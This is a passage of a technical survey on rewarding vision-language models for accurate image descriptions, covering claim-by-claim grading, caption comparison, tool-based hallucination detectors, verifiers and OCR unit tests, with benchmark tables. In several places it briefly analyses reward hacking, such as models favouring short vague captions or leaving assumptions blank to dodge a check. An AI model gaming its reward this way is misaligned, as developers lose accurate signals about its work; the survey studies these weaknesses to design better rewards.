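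Another test compared scoring answers by the number of rejected claims with scoring them by the share of claims rejected. Using the share lowered people's agreement with the pairs from 96.7% to 83.3% and raised the trained model's hallucination rate from 13.3% to 27.1%. The share favors padded answers, because three false claims out of ten score better than two out of five. Using the number instead favors answers that claim little, since an answer with no claims gets a perfect 0. The length filter limits this, but it compares length and not content, which may help explain why Lee found long captions with fewer objects.

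### How much agreement is 96.7%?

To see whether splitting helps, Yu and colleagues had the same labeler, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, give each whole answer an overall score instead. They then trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on each set of pairs. They also tried a smaller labeler and an existing set of pairs graded by GPT-4V:

| Source of the pairs | Pairs people agreed with | Object HalBench, response-level hallucination rate |
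|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, whole answers | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| OmniLMM 12B, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V | 92.3% | 37.9% |

Without this training, LLaVA 1.5 7B hallucinated in 54.5% of descriptions, so training on whole-answer grades brought almost no improvement. Splitting helped even a 12B labeler produce more useful pairs than GPT-4V had, although GPT-4V's pairs also came from other models' answers.

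The agreement figures are less impressive than they look, because a pair counts as agreement if people consider the preferred answer at least as good as the other one. Ties therefore count in the labeler's favour. If people see a tie in a share $t$ of the pairs and the labeler guesses on the rest, agreement will be

$$t + \frac{1-t}{2} = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

If a third of the pairs were ties, guessing would score 66.7%, the same as whole-answer scoring. The claim-by-claim labeler would still be right in 95% of the other pairs, so its advantage doesn't depend on ties. The paper doesn't report how many ties there were.

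The sample may also have been small. The agreement figures for RLAIF-V's own variants (96.7%, 90.0%, 83.3% and 66.7%) all match multiples of 1/30, which would fit a check of only 30 pairs. The large and small labelers would then differ by two pairs. The hallucination rates are firmer evidence that splitting works, because the gap between 20.6% and 53.1% is nearly 100 of Object HalBench's 300 descriptions.

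Splitting wasn't the only change, however. The prompt for whole answers covered helpfulness as well as accuracy, while the yes-or-no questions covered only accuracy. Some of the difference may come from asking the labeler to judge one thing instead of two. That could itself be an advantage of splitting. Zou and colleagues' judges often preferred an answer because it offered more, and a yes-or-no question about a dog contains nothing extra that could sway the labeler.

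### The results in 2024

The full method used four rounds of training with 4,000 questions each. For the 7B model, making and grading the answers took 48 hours on a machine with eight A100 processors, compared with six hours for the training itself. Yu and colleagues also trained OmniLMM 12B with OmniLMM 12B as its own labeler:

| Model | Object HalBench, hallucination rate | MHumanEval, hallucination rate found by people | RefoMB, trustworthiness win rate against GPT-4V |
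|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 54.5% | 67.1% | 36.9% |
| After RLAIF-V | 10.5% | 44.5% | 47.2% |
| Its labeler, LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 12.6% | 53.4% | 44.4% |
| OmniLMM 12B | 19.4% | 52.7% | 44.7% |
| After RLAIF-V with its own grades | 4.5% | 35.6% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4V | 13.6% | 45.9% | 50.0% |

After training, the 7B model hallucinated less than LLaVA-NeXT 34B, the labeler that had graded its answers, but it wasn't the better model overall. When RefoMB's judge also considered helpfulness, the 34B model won 35.4% of its comparisons with GPT-4V, and the 7B model won 22.5%.

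The self-graded 12B model shows how much an object test can miss. It had a hallucination rate of 4.5% on Object HalBench, which checks only for invented objects. On MHumanEval, where people counted every kind of error, they found at least one hallucination in 52 of its 146 answers (35.6%).

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The paper's headline result was beating GPT-4V, which dates from 2023, as does LLaVA 1.5. Newer models, such as the Qwen2.5-VL-7B that Peng and colleagues trained, also have less room to improve on this measure. The comparison between split and whole answers is more likely to stay relevant, although a stronger labeler might gain less from splitting.

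### How a model can learn from its own grades

OmniLMM could improve by grading itself even though it had no more information when grading than when writing the answers. Jing and Du (2024), in *FGAIF*, a method published a month before RLAIF-V, explain that checking a fact needs only a short answer, and that models hallucinate less in short answers. A model writing a long description also builds on its own earlier words. Once it has mentioned a platform and suitcases, it may add a train even if the image doesn't show one. The question "Is there a train?" comes without that earlier text, so the answer depends more on the image.

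The labeler doesn't have to be very accurate. Let $d$ be the probability that it rejects a false claim and $f$ the probability that it rejects a true one. If two answers have the same number of claims, with $a$ false claims in one and $b$ in the other, the expected difference in rejected claims is

$$(d-f)(a-b)$$

The answer with more false claims will tend to score worse as long as $d$ is greater than $f$. Suppose two answers make ten claims each, with three false claims in one and one in the other, and the labeler rejects 60% of false claims and 10% of true ones. If its mistakes are independent, it will rank the answers correctly 63% of the time, tie them 21% and reverse them 16%. RLAIF-V discards ties, so about 80% of the remaining pairs would be ranked correctly. Over thousands of pairs, many of the random mistakes would cancel out.

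Mistakes that the labeler makes consistently don't cancel out. If it can't read clocks, $d$ and $f$ are about equal for claims about the time, so the pairs contain no useful information about those claims. If it reads a speed limit of 30 as 80, it will reject the correct answer and accept the wrong one. Here $d$ is lower than $f$, so training reinforces the mistake. When the labeler and the student are the same model, they are likely to misread the same signs. The student may even make the mistake in every answer it writes, so training on the pairs can't discourage it.

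RefoMB gives weak evidence of this. On its larger set of 261 questions, the self-graded model's trustworthiness win rate rose from 45.4% to 54.8% overall but fell from 33.9% to 32.1% on questions about reading text. There were only 28 of those questions, so the drop could be chance. A different labeler could still have the same blind spots, since many open models share image encoders and training data. Some later methods therefore send claims to external tools instead.

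RLAIF-V's training also produces a grader for use after training. DPO's reward can be read off the model's probabilities, as Rafailov and colleagues showed, so the trained model can write several answers, score them and return the best. This reward favours short answers, and Yu and colleagues correct for that by averaging it over the answer's $T$ tokens:

$$r(y) = \frac{\beta}{T} \log \frac{\pi(y \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I,x)}$$

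Choosing the best of 16 answers lowered the self-graded model's hallucination rate on MHumanEval from 35.6% to 29.5%. The whole process still used no outside check on what was in the images.

### What splitting loses

Two claims can each be true but give a false impression together. Suppose one dog is lying between a door and a sofa, and an answer describes one dog by the door and another by the sofa. If the claims become "Is there a dog by the door?" and "Is there a dog by the sofa?", the labeler can correctly answer yes to both and miss the error. Splitting can also drop the reasons an answer gives. If an answer says that the street is wet because a cleaning truck has just passed, both the wet street and the truck may be in the photograph, but the labeler won't check whether the truck made the street wet unless the splitter makes that a separate claim.

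RLAIF-V also has no rule like *HalLoc*'s against counting one hallucination several times. An answer that invents a red car on the left could lose three points, for the car, its color and its position, more than it would lose for two unrelated hallucinations. An answer loses one point for each rejected claim, whether the claim is about a nonexistent person or the number of buttons on a coat.

Leaving out opinions is sensible, since the image can't settle whether a scene is lonely. But the splitter may also discard a real error as subjective, such as a description of a cheerful birthday party as frightening. Negative claims are another weak point, because the language model is instructed to keep words such as "not" when it writes the question. If it asks "Is the dog not wearing a collar?", a labeler that sees no collar could reasonably answer either yes or no.

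Omissions never become claims at all, since the labeler can't reject a sentence that the model didn't write.

In FGAIF, ChatGPT sorts the claims in each part of a sentence into three types (the existence of objects, their attributes and the relations between them), and LLaVA 1.5 checks them against the image. Jing and Du use the results to train a separate reward model for each type. During PPO, the three models grade each part of a sentence, so the penalty for mentioning a dog that isn't in the image falls near the words that mention it. RLAIF-V instead marks the whole answer as worse than another. FGAIF's types also let a developer penalize some errors more than others. But FGAIF has no separate type for misread text, and it doesn't penalize omissions.

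### Comparing two captions

*ClaimDiff-RL* (May 2026) reveals omissions by comparing the model's caption with another caption of the same image. A model judge lists the differences between the two and checks each one against the image. If only the other caption mentions a shop sign, the list includes the missing sign.

The judge uses the other caption to find things to check, without assuming it is correct. For each difference, the judge decides whether the image supports one caption, both or neither. It then names any error in either caption, such as a wrong colour or a missing detail, and rates its severity from 1 to 3. Invented content is usually a 3, missing facts a 2 and poor style a 1. With the default weights, errors rated 3, 2 and 1 deduct 1.6, 1.25 and 1 points respectively.

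Let $D$ be the number of differences, $E_A$ the weighted errors in the model's caption, $E_B$ those in the other caption, and $W$ the largest weight. The method offers two rewards:

$$R_{\text{relative}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{E_A - E_B}{2WD} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{actor-only}} = 1 - \frac{E_A}{WD}$$

The relative reward is also limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose two captions have five differences. The model's caption invents a boat and omits a shop sign, for 2.85 points of error. The other caption omits a bicycle, for 1.25 points, and the image supports both captions on the remaining two differences. The relative reward is 0.40 and the actor-only reward is 0.64. If the model's caption also mentions a real lamp post that the other caption omits, the rewards rise to 0.48 and 0.70. Both rewards therefore encourage true details, but the relative reward rises more because it also counts the other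 caption's omission against that caption.

Some rules guard against reward hacking. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward, because full marks would make a short, vague caption a safe choice. A caption also loses about 10% of its reward for every hedge, such as "possibly" or "appears", beyond one per 90 words. This cut hedges from 1.75 to 0.89 per hundred words. The penalty doesn't depend on the image, so a caption that hedges for good reason, such as a blurred photograph, still loses reward.

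The experiments used Qwen3-VL-32B, which had first learned from captions written by Gemini-3-Pro-Preview. Gemini also wrote the comparison captions and acted as the judge. As a baseline, Gemini scored whole captions from 0 to 10, with or without a comparison caption. These whole-caption scores quickly reduced hallucinations, but the captions became shorter and left out more facts. The Capability benchmark, which tests captions on objects, numbers, colours and other details, shows the effect:

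| Model | Average F1 | Counting | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 44.1 | 57.9 |
| Whole-caption score, no comparison caption | 65.8 | 31.1 | 55.6 |
| Whole-caption score, with comparison caption | 67.9 | 37.0 | 57.2 |
| Actor-only reward | 69.3 | 45.6 | 59.0 |
| Relative reward | 71.5 | 49.8 | 64.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 75.7 | 48.5 | 62.8 |

The relative reward improved the captions overall, and the model trained with it slightly outscored Gemini on counting and spatial relations. Giving the whole-caption judge a comparison caption also helped, but the model trained that way still ended up worse than before training. So most of the benefit seems to come from having the judge work through the differences one at a time.

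Changing the severity weights moves the model between inventing too much and saying too little. These are average errors per caption with the relative reward, on 160 images with human-written captions:

| Weights for severity 1, 2 and 3 | Hallucinations | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

No setting is best on both measures. The same trade-off exists in RLAIF-V, but it is hidden because the score has no term for missing facts.

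*ClaimDiff-RL* also has Gemini judge captions of the same 160 images with and without human-written captions for comparison. With the human-written captions, Gemini reported 1.52 hallucinations and 0.80 missing facts per caption. Without them, it reported 0.97 and 0.44. Three experts checked about 300 of Gemini's labels and found 87% correct. Even if 13% of the 1.52 reported hallucinations were mistakes, about 1.3 per caption would be real, which is more than the 0.97 Gemini reported without the human-written captions.

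The comparison is imperfect because the instructions also changed. Without a human caption, Gemini had to split the text into claims and check each one, much as RLAIF-V does, and ignore missing background details. For hallucinations, the result therefore suggests that a second description exposes false claims that splitting alone misses. For example, if one caption mentions three chairs and the other mentions four, the mismatch gives the judge a reason to count them.

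It is less clear how well this works in training, where Gemini wrote the comparison captions itself. If Gemini overlooks the same detail that the trained model leaves out, the captions don't differ on it, so the judge doesn't check it. The correlation between Gemini's counts and those of a second judge, GPT-5.2, was 0.54 for hallucinations and 0.33 for missing facts, so omissions remain hard to grade even with a human caption to compare against.

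### Checking what a reasoning step assumes

Most claims in a description can be checked separately, but the steps of a solution depend on earlier ones. Suppose a geometry problem shows a circle with a radius of 3, and a model reads the radius as 2, then correctly calculates an area of 4π. A grader that checks only the calculation will approve it. If a grader gives the step a low score instead, the score doesn't show whether the model misread the figure or made a mathematical error.

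Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, separate the two questions. Their method is for process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer:

1. The model solving the problem writes down what each step assumes about the image, such as "the radius is 2", or states that the step doesn't depend on the image.
2. Another model reads the image once and lists its measurements, relations and structure.
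3. A matching procedure compares each assumption with this list and gives it a support value $p_j$ between 0 and 1.
4. The support values combine into one reliability score for the solution, which scales the rewards of the steps that depend on the image.

With $M$ assumptions and a tiny constant $\epsilon$ that prevents the logarithm of zero, the reliability score is

$$r = \exp\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log(\epsilon + p_j)\right)$$

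The reliability score is a geometric mean, so one low value can pull it down sharply. If three assumptions have a support of 1 and the fourth has 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.75 but the reliability score is only about 0.32. A low score shrinks the rewards for visual steps towards zero, so a fluent step based on a false reading gets little reward. Purely mathematical steps keep their rewards. Because the list of facts is the same for every solution to a problem, the method doesn't need a new tool call for each step.

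On VisualProcessBench, a set of solutions with each step labelled as right or wrong, the system scored 67.5 on Macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect steps. VisualPRM, an earlier process reward model, scored 62.0. Removing or changing parts of the system shows where the improvement came from:

| What the step grader received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Image and list of facts | 67.5 |
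| Image and an ordinary caption | 63.4 |
| Image only | 62.1 |
| Image and scrambled facts | 59.8 |
| List of facts only | 54.9 |

The list added 5.4 points for the same grader, while an ordinary caption added 1.3. Scrambled facts were worse than none, so a faulty list can mislead a grader that would otherwise have relied on the image. It is hard to explain why the score fell to 35.8, far below the 62.1 with no list, when Wang and colleagues dropped facts from the list.

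These gains probably come from the list of facts, which the grader also reads as text, and not from the reliability score. The score multiplies each reward by a positive number, which can make the reward smaller but can't turn approval into rejection. As the paper describes the test, VisualProcessBench counts only whether the grader approves or rejects a step, so the score can't change the result.

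The other judges that Wang and colleagues tested also improved with the list, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 67.1 to 68.6 and Qwen3-VL-235B from 58.5 to 65.5. Qwen3-VL-235B's gain is striking because it had produced the examples that taught the smaller model to list facts, although it had the correct solutions then, which made that job easier. Still, part of its difficulty as a judge may have been in using what it could see, as with Zou and colleagues' judge that read the book title correctly and then rejected it.

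The reliability score can matter when a grader chooses among several solutions, because the size of the rewards then affects the ranking. When the grader chose the best of eight solutions, InternVL2.5-38B's average accuracy on six tests rose from 45.4% to 55.2%, compared with 50.7% when VisualPRM chose. For the 8B model, the two graders were almost level at 41.7% and 41.4%, and VisualPRM did better on two of the six tests. These results don't separate the effect of the reliability score from that of the list.

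A single score for the whole solution is also imprecise. If the model misreads one angle, every step that uses the image gets a smaller reward, including steps that read it correctly. The method also relies on the model to report its own assumptions, so a step that uses the image keeps its full reward if the model doesn't report that it does. Wang and colleagues use the scores only to choose among finished solutions, so the model can't learn to exploit this. If a developer used the scores as training rewards, the model could easily learn to avoid the check by leaving the assumptions blank.

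## Sending each claim to a detector, a text reader or a search engine

RLAIF-V uses the same labeler for every question, so a labeler that can't read clocks will keep approving wrong times. Another design sends each claim to a tool that suits it, such as a detector for objects, OCR for signs or a search engine for history. Chen, Wang and colleagues described an early system of this kind, UNIHD, in *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024). UNIHD only detects hallucinations, but a developer could use its verdicts to build preference pairs for training.

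### Four tools and one judge

UNIHD has four steps:

1. GPT-4V or Gemini splits the answer into claims.
2. The same model reads the claims under four sets of instructions, one for each tool. For each claim it writes a query, or "none" if the tool isn't needed.
3. The tools run at the same time.
4. The model receives the image, the claims and everything the tools returned. It marks each claim as a hallucination or not and gives a reason.

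| Kind of claim | Tool | What the tool returns |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and their number | Grounding DINO, an object detector | A box for each object it finds |
| Colour, position, action | GPT-4V or Gemini again | Short answers to simple questions |
| Text in the image | MAERec, a text reader | The words it finds and where they are |
| Outside facts | Google, through a service called Serper | Snippets from the top results |

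Only three of these tools supply evidence from outside the judge. For attributes, the judge answers its own questions, much as RLAIF-V's self-graded model did. The search engine receives two questions that the model writes from the claim, but not the image. The model is instructed to make these questions "effective and skeptical".

### What the tools added

Chen and colleagues tested UNIHD on MHaluBench, a set they built from 200 image captions, 200 answers to questions about images, and 220 pictures made by image generators. Three annotators labelled every claim and agreed well. These are the results for the captions and answers, in per cent:

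| Judge | False claims caught | True claims accepted | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V alone | 74.2 | 76.2 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4V with two worked examples | 80.0 | 78.4 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4V with tools (UNIHD) | 85.3 | 77.7 | 81.6 |
| Gemini alone | 42.2 | 89.5 | 62.3 |
| Gemini with two worked examples | 66.8 | 84.6 | 74.7 |
| Gemini with tools (UNIHD) | 72.4 | 83.5 | 77.4 |

UNIHD caught five or six more of every hundred false claims than the same judge given two worked examples, and wrongly rejected about one more of every hundred true ones. The tools added about 2.6 points of Macro-F1 for each judge, less than the two worked examples had added (4.1 points for GPT-4V and 12.5 for Gemini). The test used ready-made claims, so it doesn't count mistakes in splitting the answers into claims.

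The tools helped noticeably with misread text and wrong facts but hardly at all with attributes, which is consistent with the attribute tool being the judge itself. But Chen and colleagues made this comparison only on claims that were hallucinations. A judge that rejected more claims about text, whether true or false, would also seem to improve, and the breakdown doesn't show how many true ones it rejected.

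They also used UNIHD, with GPT-4V as its judge, to compare the hallucination rates of several models. GPT-4V had the lowest rate in most conditions, but it was judging its own answers. They called UNIHD the "golden detector" for this comparison, although it had missed 15% of the false claims in their own test.

These scores are dated, since GPT-4V and the first Gemini are several generations old. In *HalluScope*'s caption tests, GPT-5.5 detected 85% of object errors, 73% of attribute errors and 64% of relation errors. An object detector would therefore probably help less today than a good check on relations. UNIHD checks relations using only the detector's boxes and the judge's own answers. The caption tests don't cover misread signs or outside facts, where UNIHD's tools helped most.

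### A misread sign

Suppose a photograph shows a bicycle against the wall of a brick building in an invented town, under a sign that reads "Dunmere Corn Exchange 1868". A model describes all this correctly and adds, also correctly, that the building opened in 1868. UNIHD might handle the answer like this:

| Claim | Tool output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A bicycle is leaning against the wall | Boxes around a bicycle and a wall | Accepted |
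| The sign reads "Dunmere Corn Exchange 1868" | "Dunmere Corn Exchange 1888" | Rejected |
| The building opened in 1868 | A local history page gives 1868 | Accepted |

The text reader misreads a 6 as an 8, and the judge rejects a true claim because, under UNIHD's instructions, a conflict over even a single letter makes a claim a hallucination. The rule makes sense for image generators, which often misspell words. One example in the instructions is a generated image of a car with "worlld" painted on its side. With photographs, the rule doesn't allow for the text reader's mistakes.

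Long signs are the most likely to be misread. If a text reader gets each character right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will read "STOP" perfectly 96% of the time, but the 23 characters on the corn exchange only 79% of the time. Suppose the model being graded quotes such long signs correctly in 80% of its answers, and the text reader never repeats the model's mistakes. Of every 100 quotations, the judge would reject the 20 wrong ones and about 17 of the right ones, so nearly half of its rejections would be mistaken.

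The search result in the example suggests that the text reader made an error but doesn't prove it, because the owners might have put up the sign after rebuilding in 1888. The obvious next step would be to enlarge the sign and read it again, but UNIHD runs all its tools once, before the judge receives any of their output. Graders that call tools while they reason, such as ARM-Thinker, can take that step.

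A search can also confirm a fact about the wrong thing. Suppose the answer misreads the name as "Dunmore" and says the building opened in 1902. UNIHD writes the search question from the claim, so it looks up the corn exchange in Dunmore, which may have opened in 1902. The text reader can catch the wrong name, but the date would still pass, even though it belongs to another building. Search results also go out of date. One sample question in UNIHD's instructions is who runs Twitter, and the answer on a page from 2021 would differ from the answer on one from 2023.

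Some errors happen before any tool runs. A claim that a shop is a pharmacy may depend on the sign over its door, but if the model writes "none" for text, the text reader won't read the sign. The instructions for attributes forbid questions about the number of objects, which are supposed to go to the detector, but then give "Are there two cats on the right in the image?" as an example. In another example, the judge rejects a claim that there are five people after the detector finds four, so if the detector had missed someone, the error would have had the same effect as the misread 6.

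### Choosing the reward for each question

Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*, used tool choice to compute a training reward. Their verifier, Argos, selects its checks for each training question instead of each claim, and every question comes with a correct answer. The model in training writes out its reasoning, gives the coordinates of objects it mentions, and then answers. A planner model chooses from six scoring functions according to these rules:

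- First, choose one grounding check, which tests whether the coordinates land on the right objects. There is one version for photographs and video and another for charts, documents and screenshots.
- Then choose one check of the final answer. Exact match is for yes-or-no questions, multiple choice and counts. A 5% tolerance is for measurements and other continuous numbers. For open answers, a language model decides whether the meaning is the same.
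- Add a reasoning-quality score if the reasoning matters for the task.

For a photograph, the grounding check gives the name of the object to a detector, which draws a box. A segmentation model then traces the object's outline inside the box. A point scores 1 if it falls within the outline and 0 if it doesn't, and the grounding score $G$ is the average over all points. The reasoning score $Q$ is the probability that a larger model assigns to the answer after reading the question and the reasoning and viewing the image. With the weights that Tan and colleagues chose, the whole reward is

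$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \\[4pt] \dfrac{1 + G + 0.1\,Q}{2.1} & \text{if the answer is right} \end{cases}$$

The answer and the grounding each have a weight of 1, and the reasoning has a weight of 0.1. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, however well the model located the objects. A right answer gets 0.48 if the other two scores are 0 and 1 if they are perfect. With half the points on target and a reasoning score of 0.9, it gets 0.76. A faulty detector can therefore reduce a right answer's reward by up to half, but it can't give a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one. However, when every answer to a question is wrong, GRPO gets no training signal from the differences in grounding.

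The answer checks depend on the planner choosing well. Suppose the question is when the corn exchange opened. Exact match would accept only 1868, but if the planner treated the year as a measurement, the 5% tolerance would accept any year from 1775 to 1961. Small numbers cause trouble even when the planner follows its instructions, which list probabilities among the uses of the tolerance check. The check calculates the error as

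$$\frac{|\hat{y} - y^\star|}{\max(|y^\star|, 1)}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer and $y^\star$ the correct one. Below 1, the check divides by 1 instead of the correct value. If the correct probability is 0.02, an answer of 0.06 has an error of 0.04 and passes, although it is three times too high.

Argos also has no text reader or search engine. If the model misquotes the sign in its reasoning but gives the right final answer, only the reasoning score might fall, and that score has little weight. The grounding check also doesn't cover everything the model writes about an object. For example, a point on the bicycle can pass whether the model describes the bicycle as new or rusty.

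### Small gains from the extra checks

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages, first on about 85,000 examples of reasoning written by other models, then with reinforcement learning on about 4,500 questions. Argos also filtered the first-stage examples, and only about 3.1% of the generated reasoning was usable. The model's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 85.3% on CounterCurate, which tests whether a model can tell left from right and up from down. On HallusionBench, which tests for hallucinations and visual illusions, it rose from 45.8% to 49.7%.

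To separate the effects of the checks, they ran a smaller experiment with about 1,500 training questions. All three versions started from the same first-stage model:

| Test | Answer check only | With grounding | With grounding and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 48.0 | 48.7 | 49.1 |
| SugarCrepe (choosing the correct caption) | 86.7 | 87.5 | 88.0 |
| CounterCurate | 82.5 | 81.9 | 81.9 |
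| BLINK (visual perception) | 55.8 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| CV-Bench (spatial relations, counting and depth) | 77.5 | 76.9 | 79.5 |
| EB-Habitat (planning household tasks) | 18.4 | 17.8 | 18.8 |

The grounding check changed each score by about a point or less, and three of the six went down. Using both extra checks raised the HallusionBench score by 1.1 points, or about 12 of its 1,129 questions. SugarCrepe has 7,512 questions, so its 1.3-point gain is better evidence. The large improvement on CounterCurate can't come from the extra checks during reinforcement learning, because the model trained without them did slightly better.

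In another run, training on the answer check alone made the model's grounding accuracy fall quickly, and its accuracy on new questions also fell. Argos helped prevent this. However, Argos was compared with a reward that had no grounding or reasoning scores, so the result shows that the extra scores helped but gives little evidence about the planner. Comparing the planner with a fixed rule, such as one grounding check for all photographs and another for all charts, would test whether choosing checks for each question helps enough to justify the extra work.

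Tan and colleagues also offer a proof that combining several noisy scores makes serious ranking mistakes unlikely. For two answers, one of which is better by a set margin on all $m$ scores, they bound the chance of ranking them wrongly by

$$\exp\left(-\frac{m}{4}\left(\frac{\rho\,\delta}{\sigma}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the margin as it appears in the scores, $\sigma$ measures the noise, and $\rho$ is the smallest weight divided by the largest. The proof assumes that the scores' errors are independent, which is doubtful when the detector and the larger model both struggle with the same blurred object. Unequal weights also weaken the bound. With weights of 1 and 0.1, $\rho$ is 0.1, and squaring it makes the exponent 100 times smaller. For three scores between 0 and 1, with the widest possible margin and the largest noise the proof allows, the bound is 97%, which rules out almost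 nothing. Smaller errors would tighten it, but the case for Argos depends on its experiments.

### Pages built from their own transcripts

Checking a text reader is difficult because someone has to know what text the image contains. *olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) avoids this problem by starting with the text and making the image from it. The paper's model turns scanned pages and PDFs into plain text, and its training reward comes from unit tests, which are small pass-or-fail checks.

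Claude Sonnet 4 received the image of a real page and recreated it as closely as possible as a web page. It analysed the layout, wrote the code, compared the result with the original, and corrected the code. A program then turned the web page into a new image for the text-reading model to transcribe. If Claude misread 1868 as 1888 while copying, the new image shows 1888 and the tests check for 1888, so the error doesn't affect the grade. The process cost about 12 cents per page and produced 2,186 pages with 30,381 tests, or about 14 per page.

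The tests check six things:

- Certain phrases appear exactly as written.
- Headers, footers and page numbers don't appear in the transcript.
- Passages come in the right order.
- Table cells with particular values stand in the right positions relative to each other.
- Equations look the same as the originals when displayed.
- The transcript has no long repetitions or characters from the wrong alphabet.

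The main reward is the share of tests that a transcript passes, so passing four of six tests earns 0.67. A transcript can also earn small rewards for its format. The model generated 28 transcripts of each page and was trained on their rewards with GRPO.

Poznanski and colleagues preferred tests to edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn a transcript into the correct text. A caption set beside the main text could reasonably come before or after it in a transcript. Edit distance penalizes one of these choices heavily, while a test of the order of the main passages accepts both. Edit distance can also be large between two pieces of code that display the same equation.

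On olmOCR-Bench, which uses the same kinds of tests on real documents, the overall score rose from 78.3 after supervised fine-tuning to 82.4 for the final model. The final model is an average of six separately trained with reinforcement learning, so some of the gain may come from the averaging:

| Kind of document | After fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with equations | 70.8 | 83.0 |
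| Tables | 77.9 | 84.9 |
| Several columns | 81.3 | 83.7 |
| Long passages in tiny print | 78.7 | 81.9 |
| Old scans | 45.6 | 47.7 |

The largest gains were on equations and tables, which have their own tests. Scores on old scans rose by only about two points. The training images were clean, freshly made pages, so the model got little practice with faded ink.

The tests cover only a sample of each page. If a table has 100 cells and the tests check 10 of them, they miss a single wrong cell 90% of the time. This matters less in training, because the tested cells are hidden from the model and its average reward still falls as it makes more mistakes. But passing every test doesn't show that a particular transcript is correct. Invented text is harder to catch, because a fluent sentence that isn't on the page could pass all the tests. The absence tests check for headers and footers, and the last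 test checks for repetition and strange characters.

Ordinary pages also make guessing easy. A model that replaces a blurred word with the one it expects will usually be right on a plausible page and wrong on an unusual sign. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) tests for this kind of error with TextHalu-Bench, a benchmark that includes meaningless text a model can't guess from context. A developer could add random names and numbers to the web pages before making the images, so that the tests penalize such guesses.

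### Who settles a conflict

olmOCR 2 uses the source text to determine whether a transcript is right. Argos puts the known answer first and combines the remaining scores with fixed weights. A user's photograph usually comes with neither a source text nor a known answer, so a system such as UNIHD leaves conflicts to the judge. Chen and colleagues describe one case in which the judge, GPT-4V, followed wrong evidence from a tool, and another in which it kept its original opinion even though the evidence was right.

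*ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how tools affect models that answer questions rather than grade answers, but that must also choose between a tool's output and the image. It recorded what Qwen3-VL-30B would have answered before and after each of 15,782 calls to tools such as OCR and object detection. The call changed a wrong answer to a right one in 11.8% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 9.9%. In the rest, the answer stayed right or stayed wrong. In a smaller sample, when the model was right and the tool was wrong, the model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (14%). This rate is rough because another model decided which tool outputs were wrong, and its judgments varied between runs.

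A more controlled test used objects that were definitely in the image and replaced the detector's output with a message. When the message said that the detector had found the object, the model gave an average probability of 99% that the object was visible. When the message falsely said that the detector had found nothing, the average fell to 14%. Telling the model to distrust tools that contradicted the image raised that average only to 46%. If judges behave in the same way, letting them see the image won't correct many of a detector's misses.

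Other models trust tools too little. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, a 2026 study of visual illusions, a model drew a straight line beside one that might be curved. It usually placed its line correctly, but then often called the other line straight even when it clearly curved away. In mathematics, *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) found that models sided with their own reasoning in more than half of their conflicts with a tool. Telling a judge to trust tools more, or less, would therefore fix some errors and cause others.

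Liu and colleagues skip tool calls that are unlikely to help. Their controller, a simple classifier, takes the conversation and the proposed call as input, but not the image. It cut the number of calls per question from 2.73 to 1.02, and average accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. Fewer calls mean fewer chances for a tool to mislead the model, but the controller can't predict that a text reader will misread a 6 as an 8.

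It also helps to record why a check failed. *OpenVLHarness* (2026) has one model review another's tool use and classify each failure as a missing tool call, a wrong output, an unusable output, an ignored output or faulty reasoning. In the corn exchange example, the record would show a wrong output, so the developer would look for a better text reader. If the reader had returned 1868 and the judge had still rejected the claim, a better reader wouldn't have helped.

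When the grades are for training, the judge doesn't have to settle every conflict. A developer could leave the claim out of the answer's score when the text reader and the search result give different years for the sign, as SENTINEL did with uncertain objects. The model then wouldn't be penalized for reading the sign correctly, but it would learn little about the signs that are hardest for tools to read.

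## A reward model that calls its own tools: ARM-Thinker

Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained *ARM-Thinker*, a reward model that chooses a tool while it is grading, reads the result, and can then call another, whereas UNIHD's judge can't gather more evidence once the tools have run. They presented it at the CVPR conference in June 2026.

In the paper's opening example, the question is which zip code a consumer complaint form should go to, according to a long document. One answer gives 89104 and the other gives 89706. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the open model that ARM-Thinker started from, calls no tool and picks the wrong answer. Its output cites a "Mail to" section with a Las Vegas address ending in 89104. ARM-Thinker searches the document for the address, and the search returns five pages. Page 5 gives a mailing address in Carson City with the zip code 89706, so ARM-Thinker picks the right answer.

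Both numbers are plausible zip codes, so a grader has to find the right page to choose between them.

### Thinking, calling and observing

ARM-Thinker works in turns. In each turn it writes some reasoning, then either calls one tool or gives its verdict. After a call, the software runs the tool and adds the result to what the model reads in the next turn. If the call fails, the model can try again. Ding and colleagues write the whole judgment as

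$$\tau = \{(q_0,t_0,o_0),\,(q_1,t_1,o_1),\,\dots,\,(q_L,t_L,o_L)\}$$

where $q_i$ is the reasoning in turn $i$, $t_i$ the tool call and $o_i$ the observation that comes back. The loop follows ReAct, a 2022 method for language models. Each answer and image has a short name, so that the model can refer to it in a call.

| Tool | What the grader supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
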